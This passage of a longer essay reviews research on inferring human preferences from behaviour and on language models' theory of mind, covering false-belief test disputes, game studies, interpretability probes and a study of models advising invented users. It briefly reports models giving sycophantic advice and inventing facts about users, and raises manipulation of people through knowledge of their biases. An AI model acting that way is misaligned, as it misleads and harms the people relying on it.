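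Caution is a poor substitute for knowing what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann support this with a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the assistant's policy earns. For every policy the assistant could follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant has to press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. Pressing the wrong button leaves her 2 worse off than pressing the right one. If the assistant tosses a coin, it can expect to leave her 1 worse off, half of the maximum, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The theorem covers every mathematically possible reward function, including many that no human has ever had, so it does not estimate how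 badly a real assistant would do.

### Why simpler explanations do not solve it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not solve this problem. It usually does solve problems of this kind. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose a simple one. A sensible observer might expect to rule out the seemingly silly explanation that a woman acts purely out of habit, regardless of her wants, in the same way, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity is not enough here.

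They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three explanations that fit any policy and tell us nothing useful about the person. They call these degenerate pairs:

- The person wants nothing at all, and her planner simply carries out π.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever π prescribes. Her reward is 1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other.
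- The person wants to avoid doing whatever she does, and her planner always picks the action she wants least.

Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible. A system that searched for the simplest account of the woman and her crisps might well infer that she wants to do exactly what she does, and it would then find nothing to help her with.

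Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the reverse of everything in R and her planner reliably pursues the reverse of what she wants. The two are about equally simple, because a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs, but an assistant that acted on the second would work directly against her.

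The last part of the argument is that the explanation most of us would accept is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. Besides labelling this a bias, a full account of someone's planner would have to give the size of the effect for that person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation depends on the answers to thousands of such questions, and the policy π doesn't contain them.

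This last part is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. An explanation can be very complicated and still be the simplest one available. The laws of physics are complicated, and one could construct a degenerate physics whose only law is that whatever happens, happens, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless to physicists. Similarly, if human brains contain something like a reward function and something like a planner, the shortest program that produces human behaviour might have those two parts in it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program to produce π.

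I find this objection persuasive against the claim that the sensible explanation must be more complex, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor can identify what people want. The objection assumes that the brain divides neatly into wants and a mechanism for pursuing them, and the shortest description of a brain may well have many parts that are neither. Even if the brain does divide this way, the mirror-image explanation, which reverses both the wants and the mechanism, is only two minus signs longer.

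How simple an explanation is also depends on the computer language used to write it. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is written as "0" and every rival takes up pages. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in such a language. They restrict it to reasonable languages, in which basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, need only short programs, and they acknowledge that nobody has a settled definition of "reasonable". This is a gap in the formal result, but it is hard to see how anyone could exploit it, because they would have to know which explanation is correct before they could design a language that favours it.

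It is less certain how much of this applies to the methods engineers use. They discourage needless complexity with techniques called regularisation, very few of which search for the shortest program. In a note to Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation in general, though he treats it as suggestive that regularisation would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their result still holds if the measure of complexity also counts running time, so this natural fix does not work.

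### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People attribute wants and mistakes to one another every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which are claims about what counts as a preference or a mistake that nobody can deduce from observation alone. One example would be "people usually do roughly what is good for them by their own standards". Another would be "someone has made a mistake if an irrelevant number changes what they will pay". Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without some further premise.

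Even looking inside the head may not remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong describes a very simple machine whose whole program is known. It presses the first of three buttons over and over. If an outsider presses the third button, the machine switches to pressing the second, and if the outsider presses the third again, the machine switches back. There are at least three ways to describe what the machine wants. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and the outsider has performed something like coercive brain surgery on it. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the outsider has freed it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button it enjoys pressing. The program is the same in all three descriptions, but someone who wanted to know whether the outsider had wronged the machine would have to choose between them.

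Knowing the mechanism can still help if we know what its parts mean. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against a man called Bob. She holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely combination could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, either because she wants his money and has estimated her chances from the cards, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has judged from his manner that he will. The action is the same even though the two wants are opposites. If we could read her thoughts as a program and found that she had estimated her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which part of her brain estimates the cards, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

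Armstrong has restated the result as the claim that nobody could deduce a human theory of mind merely by observing humans. This seems too strong if taken literally, because a system can learn to predict people very well from observation. It does hold for separating people's wants from their mistakes, which observation alone cannot do. Armstrong also points out that, as a result, programmers who correct an error in a system that is learning someone's values are often putting in their own preferences, since they have to decide what counts as an error.

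To show how an observer could go wrong, he imagines an alien who comes to Earth to study people. She notices that they say different things in public than in private, and when calm than when upset. In her own species, statements made in public and with strong emotion are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same is true of humans. Much of what she sees supports this. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and treat them with great deference. Because their actions match their public words, she concludes that the praise is sincere and that the mockery must be some kind of bonding ritual.

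Suppose we try to correct her. We would probably explain the matter to her calmly in private, but her theory gives no weight to calm, private statements. She might even agree with us out of politeness, since she thinks that is what calm conversations are for. We could make an emotional speech in public instead, but other people's speeches would contradict ours, and she would correctly notice that ours was contrived. By now her theory has become more elaborate and harder to change, and she may also be better than any human at predicting what people will do next.

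The alien in the story is right about some people, who say what they mean only when they are angry. A psychologist might suggest that she look for facts people have a motive to lie about and check whether their public or private statements are more accurate. That would be a good experiment, but it would only tell her about honesty over facts. She would still have to decide whether a wish expressed in anger is more truly someone's own than one expressed calmly. The story shows that an intelligent and well-meaning observer could be stuck with a mistaken view of what people want, but not how likely this is. An AI system trained on human writing starts in a much better position than the alien, because that writing is full of people's accounts of what they and others want, regret and get wrong.

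### The pantry and the radiologist

A similar problem affects ordinary software. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict one thing while their makers hope for another. One example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry works well in many ways. It keeps milk in stock and introduces the owner to foods they turn out to like. But this owner can't resist Doritos, and has limited how many they eat by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that Doritos disappear quickly and orders bigger bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. No one intended this, since the manufacturer in the story makes money only if customers stay happy with the pantry.

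The pantry does well on the measure it is built around, which is predicting what its owner will eat. But the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine commander has only the time a sound takes to return, but she can convert it into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, more echoes would not help her work out what was out there.

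The same problem arises when a company uses radiologists' diagnoses to train a program to read X-rays. The program learns to predict what a radiologist would say, but the hospital wants to know what a radiologist would conclude at their best. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the data for these programs usually do not include how long the radiologist had been working. The program learns to reproduce tired radiologists' errors along with the good diagnoses, and it still passes its tests because the engineers check it against more diagnoses from tired radiologists.

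This is why more data can improve prediction without improving inference. Another million X-rays would help the program imitate the average radiologist more closely, including the mistakes. Random slips tend to cancel out as the data grow, but systematic errors remain, and a program that only predicts cannot distinguish them from the rest of the radiologist's behaviour.

Kleinberg and colleagues also have evidence from a real system, Facebook. Agan, Davenport and colleagues found that its News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even when they accounted for the user's interest in the content. In India they found the same for Hindu users with Muslim friends. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers found no such pattern in the tool that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, people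 who had to choose quickly seemed to show more bias. The likely explanation is that people scroll through a feed without much thought, and the algorithm learned from habits they would not endorse. The users may instead have told the researchers what sounded fair. The laboratory result makes that less likely to be the full explanation, but it doesn't show whether the quick choice or the considered answer is closer to what someone wants.

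Kleinberg and colleagues propose several partial remedies. A platform can compare hasty behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end, and be suspicious of content when the two diverge. It can ask a small sample of users what they are glad to have seen, and apply the answers to similar users and posts. It can also correct for known biases. For example, people click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and search engines improved once engineers allowed for this. None of these methods recovers what people want perfectly, but it would be an improvement if platforms were merely less certain that people want what they consume.

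All of these remedies involve a normative assumption, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote. It defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and says that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, whatever that might mean. Most readers will probably find this definition sensible. The alien in Armstrong's story would take the opposite view, and no amount of data on clicks would show her why she was wrong.

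### How many assumptions are enough

The impossibility result applies to an observer with no normative assumptions. Nobody builds systems without any, so how many assumptions a system needs and how hard they are to state matter more in practice.

One approach is to specify a bias in advance and estimate its strength. Owain Evans and colleagues have written programs that infer someone's preferences while also inferring how short-sighted they are, or how steeply they discount the future. This can work well if the person's bias is one the programmer has listed. In the crisps example, this means including b in the formula, but the programmer still needs some basis for deciding how much of the eating to attribute to b.

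Rohin Shah and colleagues took the more ambitious approach of learning the planner itself from data. In an early version of their paper, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, they started with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality and let it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The method rests on assumptions, so it does not contradict the theorem. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, which excludes anyone who reliably does the opposite of what they want. The other is that the program can learn the planner from examples for which it already knows the reward.

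Even one known example of this kind can help us infer what someone wants. Suppose the woman says she is completely indifferent to a certain brand of cracker, yet eats the crackers 88% of the time when they are in front of her. With d = 0, the formula gives b = 2. If crisps tempt her equally, and she acts at least roughly on what she wants, then her 73% means that she would rather not eat them. With this labelled example, we can answer a question that we could not answer from 10,000 evenings of data, but only if we believe what she said about the crackers and assume that crisps tempt her just as much.

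Optimists expect that if people labelled a fairly small number of cases as biases or preferences, the system would learn the two categories and apply them to new cases. They can also point out that people often approve of different things from the ones they do. For instance, people are more patient in what they say they prefer than in how they act. Where approval and action differ, some bias must be affecting one of them, so comparing the two could reduce the number of labels needed. A pessimist would reply that biases have too little in common. Anchoring, racial prejudice, hindsight bias and the illusion of control may differ from one another as much as any of them differs from a preference, so learning to recognise one would be little help in recognising the next.

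In the comments below Armstrong's informal version, one reader argued that a few obvious constraints would help a lot. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. If we may assume that he did not want to be stabbed, this rules out the theory that he wants the opposite of what he does. Armstrong agreed that particular bad explanations are easy to rule out, but thought that a huge number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Another reply was that an obvious assumption may turn out to be false. Suppose we tell a system that people are better than chance at getting what they want, but human activity is in fact making a disaster more likely. The system might then infer that people want the disaster.

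Nobody has yet settled this disagreement. Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. I think the optimists are right about everyday cases. It takes very few assumptions to establish that people don't want to be stabbed. The pessimists have a better case where people disagree, as they do about how much someone should eat, gamble or scroll. Businesses also have the most to gain in these cases from an answer that suits them.

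Even to a system with the right assumptions, a person's behaviour would reveal only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never done anything that would show it. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He can infer this because people want many things for the sake of other things, and a scorpion is bad for someone who values their health. On his account, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they care about. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and that she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing else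 out of it. A system that reasons like this can work out that she will want the vaccine. If it sees her get vaccinated, it can also infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

This is a promising way to extend what a system already knows about someone, particularly for events that have never happened before. It also takes people's beliefs into account. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label, and knowing that he hates anchovies makes the second explanation more likely. But the method assumes that people's wants fit together in a broadly rational way, and it needs some correctly identified wants to start from. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a want depends on a false belief. If a man wants to smoke only because he wrongly believes that smoking will hardly affect his health, a system that correctly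 identified both his belief and his want would still need to decide whether helping him means buying the cigarettes.

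## What language models learn about minds from text

Armstrong claims that nobody could deduce a human theory of mind by watching people. If that is true, it seems odd that language models pass false-belief tasks. Developers train a language model mainly by having it guess the next word in very large amounts of text and adjusting it after each guess. During most of this training, nobody tells it which passages describe a belief, a desire or a mistake.

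There is little real conflict, because a false-belief task requires only a prediction, which the impossibility result does not rule out. Text also contains much information that behaviour alone does not.

### Text as labelled data

Text can attach mental states to actions, much as a person labelling photographs attaches the word "cat" to a picture. A camera in a kitchen might record that a woman ate a bowl of crisps, while a novel or an online post about the same evening might add that she had promised herself not to, or that she felt disgusted with herself afterwards. A model will be better at continuing the sentence "He went back to the car because he thought he had left his" if it has learned how beliefs lead to searches. *Making sense of transformer success* similarly argues that theory of mind is essential for interpreting sentences with verbs such as "think", "believe" and "desire",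 and so for producing new sentences that follow from them.

Some psychologists think children learn about minds partly from language, by hearing verbs for mental states and complex sentences. Text-only language models can help test this idea because they have learned only from language. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes such a test, in which Sean Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a written false-belief task. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, so a learner seems able to develop part of this ability from language alone. GPT-3 is weak by today's standards, so the result is little evidence of how much a better learner could gain from language.

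Human writing also supplies many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. People apply them when they write that they overpaid because they were tired, or that a friend who keeps going back to a bad boyfriend is making a mistake. One honest remark about crackers was enough to suggest how the woman felt about crisps, and models learn from an enormous number of such remarks.

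But writing is also an action. Formally, "I wish I hadn't eaten them" is part of the woman's policy π, just as the eating is. She may have meant it, or she may have said it to please her doctor. To use the statement as evidence of what she wants, an observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say in such situations, and Armstrong's alien got that kind of assumption wrong.

Learning to predict text doesn't settle which assumptions about what counts as a mistake are right. A good model can continue both a diet magazine article that treats eating crisps as a lapse and an advertisement that presents them as a deserved treat. It has learned what different people count as a mistake. Which view an assistant acts on depends on its later training and instructions.

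### The dispute over false-belief scores

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the modern dispute with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), in which he gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. According to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, GPT-3.5 solved about 90%. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged by itself as the models got better at language.

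One of his stories concerns a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside, and reads the label. Asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the story had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The model might have been tracking Sam's belief separately from the facts, or it might have learned that in stories about mislabelled containers, the character is always wrong.

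In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tried to separate these explanations by changing the stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken. He wrote four variations of the popcorn story and four of a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave the answer that fit the original story every time.

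| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer about the character's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Where John left the cat | 94% |
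| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Where John left the cat | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | Where John left the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Where John left the cat | 99% |

The result for Mark is perhaps the most damaging, because he moved the cat himself and his belief is as easy to work out as John's. The model was also sensitive to meaningless changes in the prompt. When Ullman asked what Sam would be delighted to eat from the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn, but an accidental double space in an earlier version of the prompt had made it favour chocolate.

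Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than a high average score. Suppose a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. The failure would suggest that it had memorised the small products, not that it had learned to multiply with over 99% success. Kosinski had argued that we must either accept that models which pass these tests have theory of mind or stop trusting the tests in children. Ullman replies that we can trust a test for people and still doubt a machine that passes it, because we have reason to think the machine may be using a different method.

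Larger tests supported Ullman's doubts. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models on six kinds of task in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. One model scored 96% on questions about the social behaviour of animated shapes, but on a test of faux pas, in which a character unknowingly says something hurtful, even the best model did worse than always giving the most common answer. They also noted that all of Kosinski's original stories contained a false belief, so a model could score well by always expecting one. When they added stories with true beliefs and changes like Ullman's, making 183 questions in all, accuracy fell on the altered stories.

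Kosinski later made his test much harder. In the 2024 version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each false-belief story comes with three closely matched stories in which the character is not mistaken, along with reversed versions of all four. A model has to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do.

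Strict scoring could account for much of GPT-3.5's fall from roughly 90% to 20%. A model that answers each prompt correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 16 right only about 19% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and Ullman's results suggest that many came from the stories without a false belief. If errors were independent, GPT-4's 75% would mean that it answered about 98% of the individual prompts correctly, which is hard to explain by a habit of always predicting that the character is mistaken.

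GPT-4 may still have learned a more elaborate pattern. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for further tests of explanations such as associative learning, which researchers also test for in animals.

### What the errors were about

A wrong answer on an altered story doesn't show which step went wrong. To answer correctly when the bag is transparent, a model has to infer that Sam sees the popcorn, that seeing it tells her what it is, and that she will then ignore the label. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story in small steps to find out where models failed, and concluded that they often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding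 Large Language Models* that spelling out such inferences removed many of the errors, so at least part of the problem was missing knowledge about transparent containers. Test designers can check for such problems by including stories in which the character's belief is correct, as *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) does, because a model that fails those has probably not understood the story.

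*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of models and people from this period. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, with a total of 1,907 people on five kinds of test. The models and the people all got nearly perfect scores on the standard false-belief task. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints, and explaining stories that involve things such as misdirection, but it did worse on the test about faux pas.

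In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. The GPT models answered that the character did know in only two of 349 responses. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right, so it could make the inference even though it hadn't given it as a definite answer. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original test, but the follow-up suggested it did so because it tended to assume that characters didn't know.

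They also tried changes like Ullman's on 757 people, who failed on half of them. This weakens the claim that the changes are trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. Some of the stories are also a little misleading. The one about Mark ends by saying that he and John don't know what happened while they were away, and a hurried reader might think this includes the cat being moved. This doesn't explain GPT-3.5's failures, because its answers barely changed in response to whole sentences about what Sam could see or had been told, but future studies will need to test people on altered stories too.

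Another worry is that models have already seen the tests, because the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the published ones. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. GPT-4 seems to have had a real but uneven skill at answering questions about characters in short stories. Such tests are less useful now that the strongest models pass most of them, and newer research has moved on to games in which the model has to act.

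### Games against an opponent

A player who understands the opponent should win more often. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 separately run model agents and 251 people play two games against computer opponents. "Mentalization" means using a theory of mind.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking benefits the employee if the employer doesn't inspect, so the employee does best by predicting the employer's choice. A computer played the employer for 150 rounds. It tracked the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the player's expectations.

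Two of the models played very badly when asked only to choose. DeepSeek worked on only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 on 4.8%, although the employer could learn to exploit this. When Sohail and colleagues told the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 0.37 to 0.56, and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 0.50. People earned about 0.55. GPT-5's payoff was not significantly different from theirs, at 0.53, even without being told to predict.

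The models' predictions suggest that the prompt did not switch on a theory of mind in some of them. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did significantly worse, yet both earned more when they made predictions. Part of the benefit may have come from getting the models to vary their choices, since groups that switched more often tended to earn more.

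The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters replacing the names of the moves to avoid any favourites the models might have picked up from text. The three computer opponents ranged from one that didn't reason about the player's mind to one that reasoned about what the player expected. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. People and DeepSeek did worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better.

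The result shows that a language model can adjust to an opponent's reasoning over many rounds, which is a different skill from answering questions about Sally. But it doesn't establish that GPT-5 understands opponents better than people would under equal conditions, because the models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds.

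Winning a game doesn't show that a player has worked out what the opponent believes, because a player can win by noticing patterns in the opponent's moves. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) separated inferring beliefs from noticing patterns by using opponents whose beliefs they could read exactly. In their version of hide-and-seek, each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins otherwise. The more sophisticated opponents keep a running estimate of what the other player will do, and researchers can compare this estimate with the model's report of what the opponent believes.

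The main test of a strong model used GPT-5.4. When given the opponent's rules, the model reproduced the opponent's action probabilities almost exactly on 96.3% of the test points, so it could follow the recursive reasoning. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's belief from the history of play, and its reports were less accurate than a fixed guess of 50% (an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013). Asking it to report the opponent's belief before forecasting the next move did not reliably improve the forecast.

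Xie and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed. In a small test of 54 decisions, this raised how often it chose the best available action from 66.7% to 96.3%. GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using a correct belief than at working one out. They saw a related gap in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After training on examples of good play, it went from losing by 13.5 points per match as seeker to winning by 2.3. Yet a similarly trained version still reported the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a fixed guess would.

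The apparent conflict with GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors may come from what the two studies measured. Sohail and colleagues measured winnings and fitted models of reasoning to the choices, while Xie and colleagues checked beliefs directly, and a player could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The hide-and-seek opponents' beliefs also stayed fairly close to 50%, which is why a fixed guess did so well. Opponents with stronger beliefs might be easier to read. GPT-5.4 may also be less limited outside such simple games, because people there reveal far more about what they think than they can through a string of ones and zeros.

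### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

Suppose a shopper in a story puts a sealed carton of spoiled milk in her basket. A model might correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is spoiled. Someone could then ask whether she will pay for it or complain to the shop, and whether paying would be reasonable. The answers follow from her ignorance, so a person who got the first question right would usually get the others right too.

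*SimpleToM* (2024) tested models on short everyday stories in which one character lacks a piece of information. The leading models of the time were much better at saying what the character knows (explicit theory of mind) than at using that to predict or judge what the character does (applied theory of mind). They also did far better in some kinds of situation than in others, so a good score on one set of stories may not carry over to another.

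Researchers draw a similar distinction for models that take part in a situation themselves. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do when asked, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. A model playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock shows some literal theory of mind if it predicts rock, but fails at the functional kind if it then plays scissors. *Position* (2024), whose full title calls theory-of-mind benchmarks broken, tested models in simple games with very simple partners and found that they could do well on either kind and badly on the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and reports that what models say others will do is not a consistent guide to their own actions.

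Functional theory of mind matters more for manipulation, because a fraudster who knows that a widower is lonely gains nothing unless he uses that knowledge. The gap between what a model infers and what it acts on would be a poor safeguard, since anyone can tell the model to act on its inferences. Telling GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent first raised its winnings to about the human level, and GPT-5 reached almost the same level without the instruction.

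### The person behind the prompt

The only information a language model has about a user is what they have typed and what it has stored about them. For example, a woman might ask whether she should accept a job in another city without mentioning that her partner has just lost his job or that her child is already unhappy about changing schools. A friend who didn't know these things would still know that she has a home life and might ask about it.

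In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Leqi (2026) argue that language models have no explicit representation of the person beyond the text they are given. They named the problem after a television series in which office workers have no memory of their lives outside work. In their view, the model lacks facts about the person and does not register which kinds are missing.

The study tested five models from companies including Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek on 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. In the simplest condition, the model received only the question. In another, it also received a "memory", a short summary of the person's age, situation, roles and health. In a third, it received a checklist of six kinds of information that might be missing, such as the person's health, deadlines, money and feelings, each marked as unknown. The last condition combined the checklist with the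 summary. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| What the model received | Answers with invented facts | Relevant unknowns mentioned per answer | Harmful advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0–1.0% | 1.8–2.6 | 4.7–19.0% | 7.3–20.3% |
| Memory | 3.7–11.7% | 1.1–2.2 | 2.0–13.0% | 1.3–6.7% |
| Checklist | 0–0.3% | 3.5–5.8 | 1.0–10.3% | 1.7–9.3% |
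| Checklist and memory | 1.7–4.0% | 2.9–4.2 | 0.7–9.0% | 0–3.7% |

Sycophancy here means supporting what the person wants to do without raising critical missing information. When the models had a memory of the person, they all invented more facts about them and mentioned fewer of the things they didn't know. In one example, a 67-year-old man who has had prostate cancer wants to stop getting recommended vaccines and asks for a letter telling his doctor. With his details in memory, Claude Sonnet 4 noted the cancer but still wrote the letter. When it also had the checklist, it held off on writing the letter and asked whether he had spoken to his oncologist.

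However, the memory also reduced harmful advice and sycophancy in all five models, and the judge found the answers more useful. The problem seems to be that having a few facts about someone made the models more likely to guess others. Litvak and Leqi also slightly overstate the checklist's effect. They write that it cut harmful advice by more than half across all five models, but for Qwen3 the figure fell only from 14.3% to 10.3%.

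The models may still have some representation of what they are missing. Giving a model a checklist of information it might be missing will naturally lead it to mention more unknowns, but it may have already had the relevant knowledge without using it. That would be another case of a model failing to apply what it has learned. The people were invented and another language model did the scoring, so the size of the effect with real users is uncertain. Even so, these newer models filled in details about a person who was asking them for help, whereas GPT-4 would not commit to what Lisa knew in the curtains story because the story didn't specify it.

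### Beliefs inside the model

All of this evidence comes from answers and choices, which cannot fully distinguish keeping track of beliefs from using a shortcut. Researchers can also look inside openly released models. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. If the model keeps track of what a character believes, its activations should contain that information.

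In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave language models short stories in which a character either sees or misses a change, such as a colleague swapping the milk in a jug. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes learned to tell whether a statement was true from the character's point of view and whether it was actually true, so the activations contained separate information about the character's belief and about reality.

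A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore pushed the model's activations in the directions the probes had found while it was answering questions. This greatly changed its performance on theory-of-mind questions, and it also affected other kinds of question, such as predicting what a character would do. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the information, though it doesn't show how the model derives that information.

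In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues worked out much of that process for Llama-3-70B, another open model from Meta. They gave the model stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. If the character had no way of knowing, the right answer is "unknown".

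To solve the task, the model appears to give each character, object and drink an internal tag for its place in the order of the story, such as "first character" or "second drink". At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together with the tag for the drink. When asked about Bob and the bottle, the model looks back to where those two tags occur together and retrieves the tag for the drink. It then uses that tag to look back again and retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback mechanism.

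They tested this account by running the model on two stories and copying selected activations from one run into the other. If the model uses the tag for the drink, replacing "first drink" with "second drink" should make it answer "coffee" for Bob's bottle, and it did. When they copied activations from a later layer, after the model had fetched the word itself, the answer became the drink from the other story. If the model were only matching familiar story patterns, there would be no reason to expect the answer to change in these two different ways.

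The mechanism also tracks who saw what. If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another tag to mark this and uses it to add Bob's actions to what Carla knows. When the researchers copied this tag into a story in which she couldn't see him, the model's answer about her belief changed from "unknown" to what Bob had put in the bottle.

This mechanism keeps one character's beliefs separate from another's, which is evidence against the view that language models only repeat answers to familiar puzzles. But the stories are short and formulaic, and they state outright whether one character can see the other. Pi and colleagues found that models often failed when they had to infer what a character could see from the fact that a bag was transparent, which is what one would expect if the mechanism works but sometimes receives the wrong facts. The experiments also concern beliefs about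 drinks and milk jugs, so they don't show whether a model represents the difference between what a person wants and what the person does by mistake.

Researchers do not know whether the strongest models work the same way. Sohail and colleagues cite a finding from several open models that larger models had a greater share of activations that responded to another person's perspective, so the ability may grow with size. But they could not look for anything similar in GPT-5, because OpenAI does not give outside researchers access to the model's internal workings.

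## The argument that a model of human irrationality makes an algorithm manipulative

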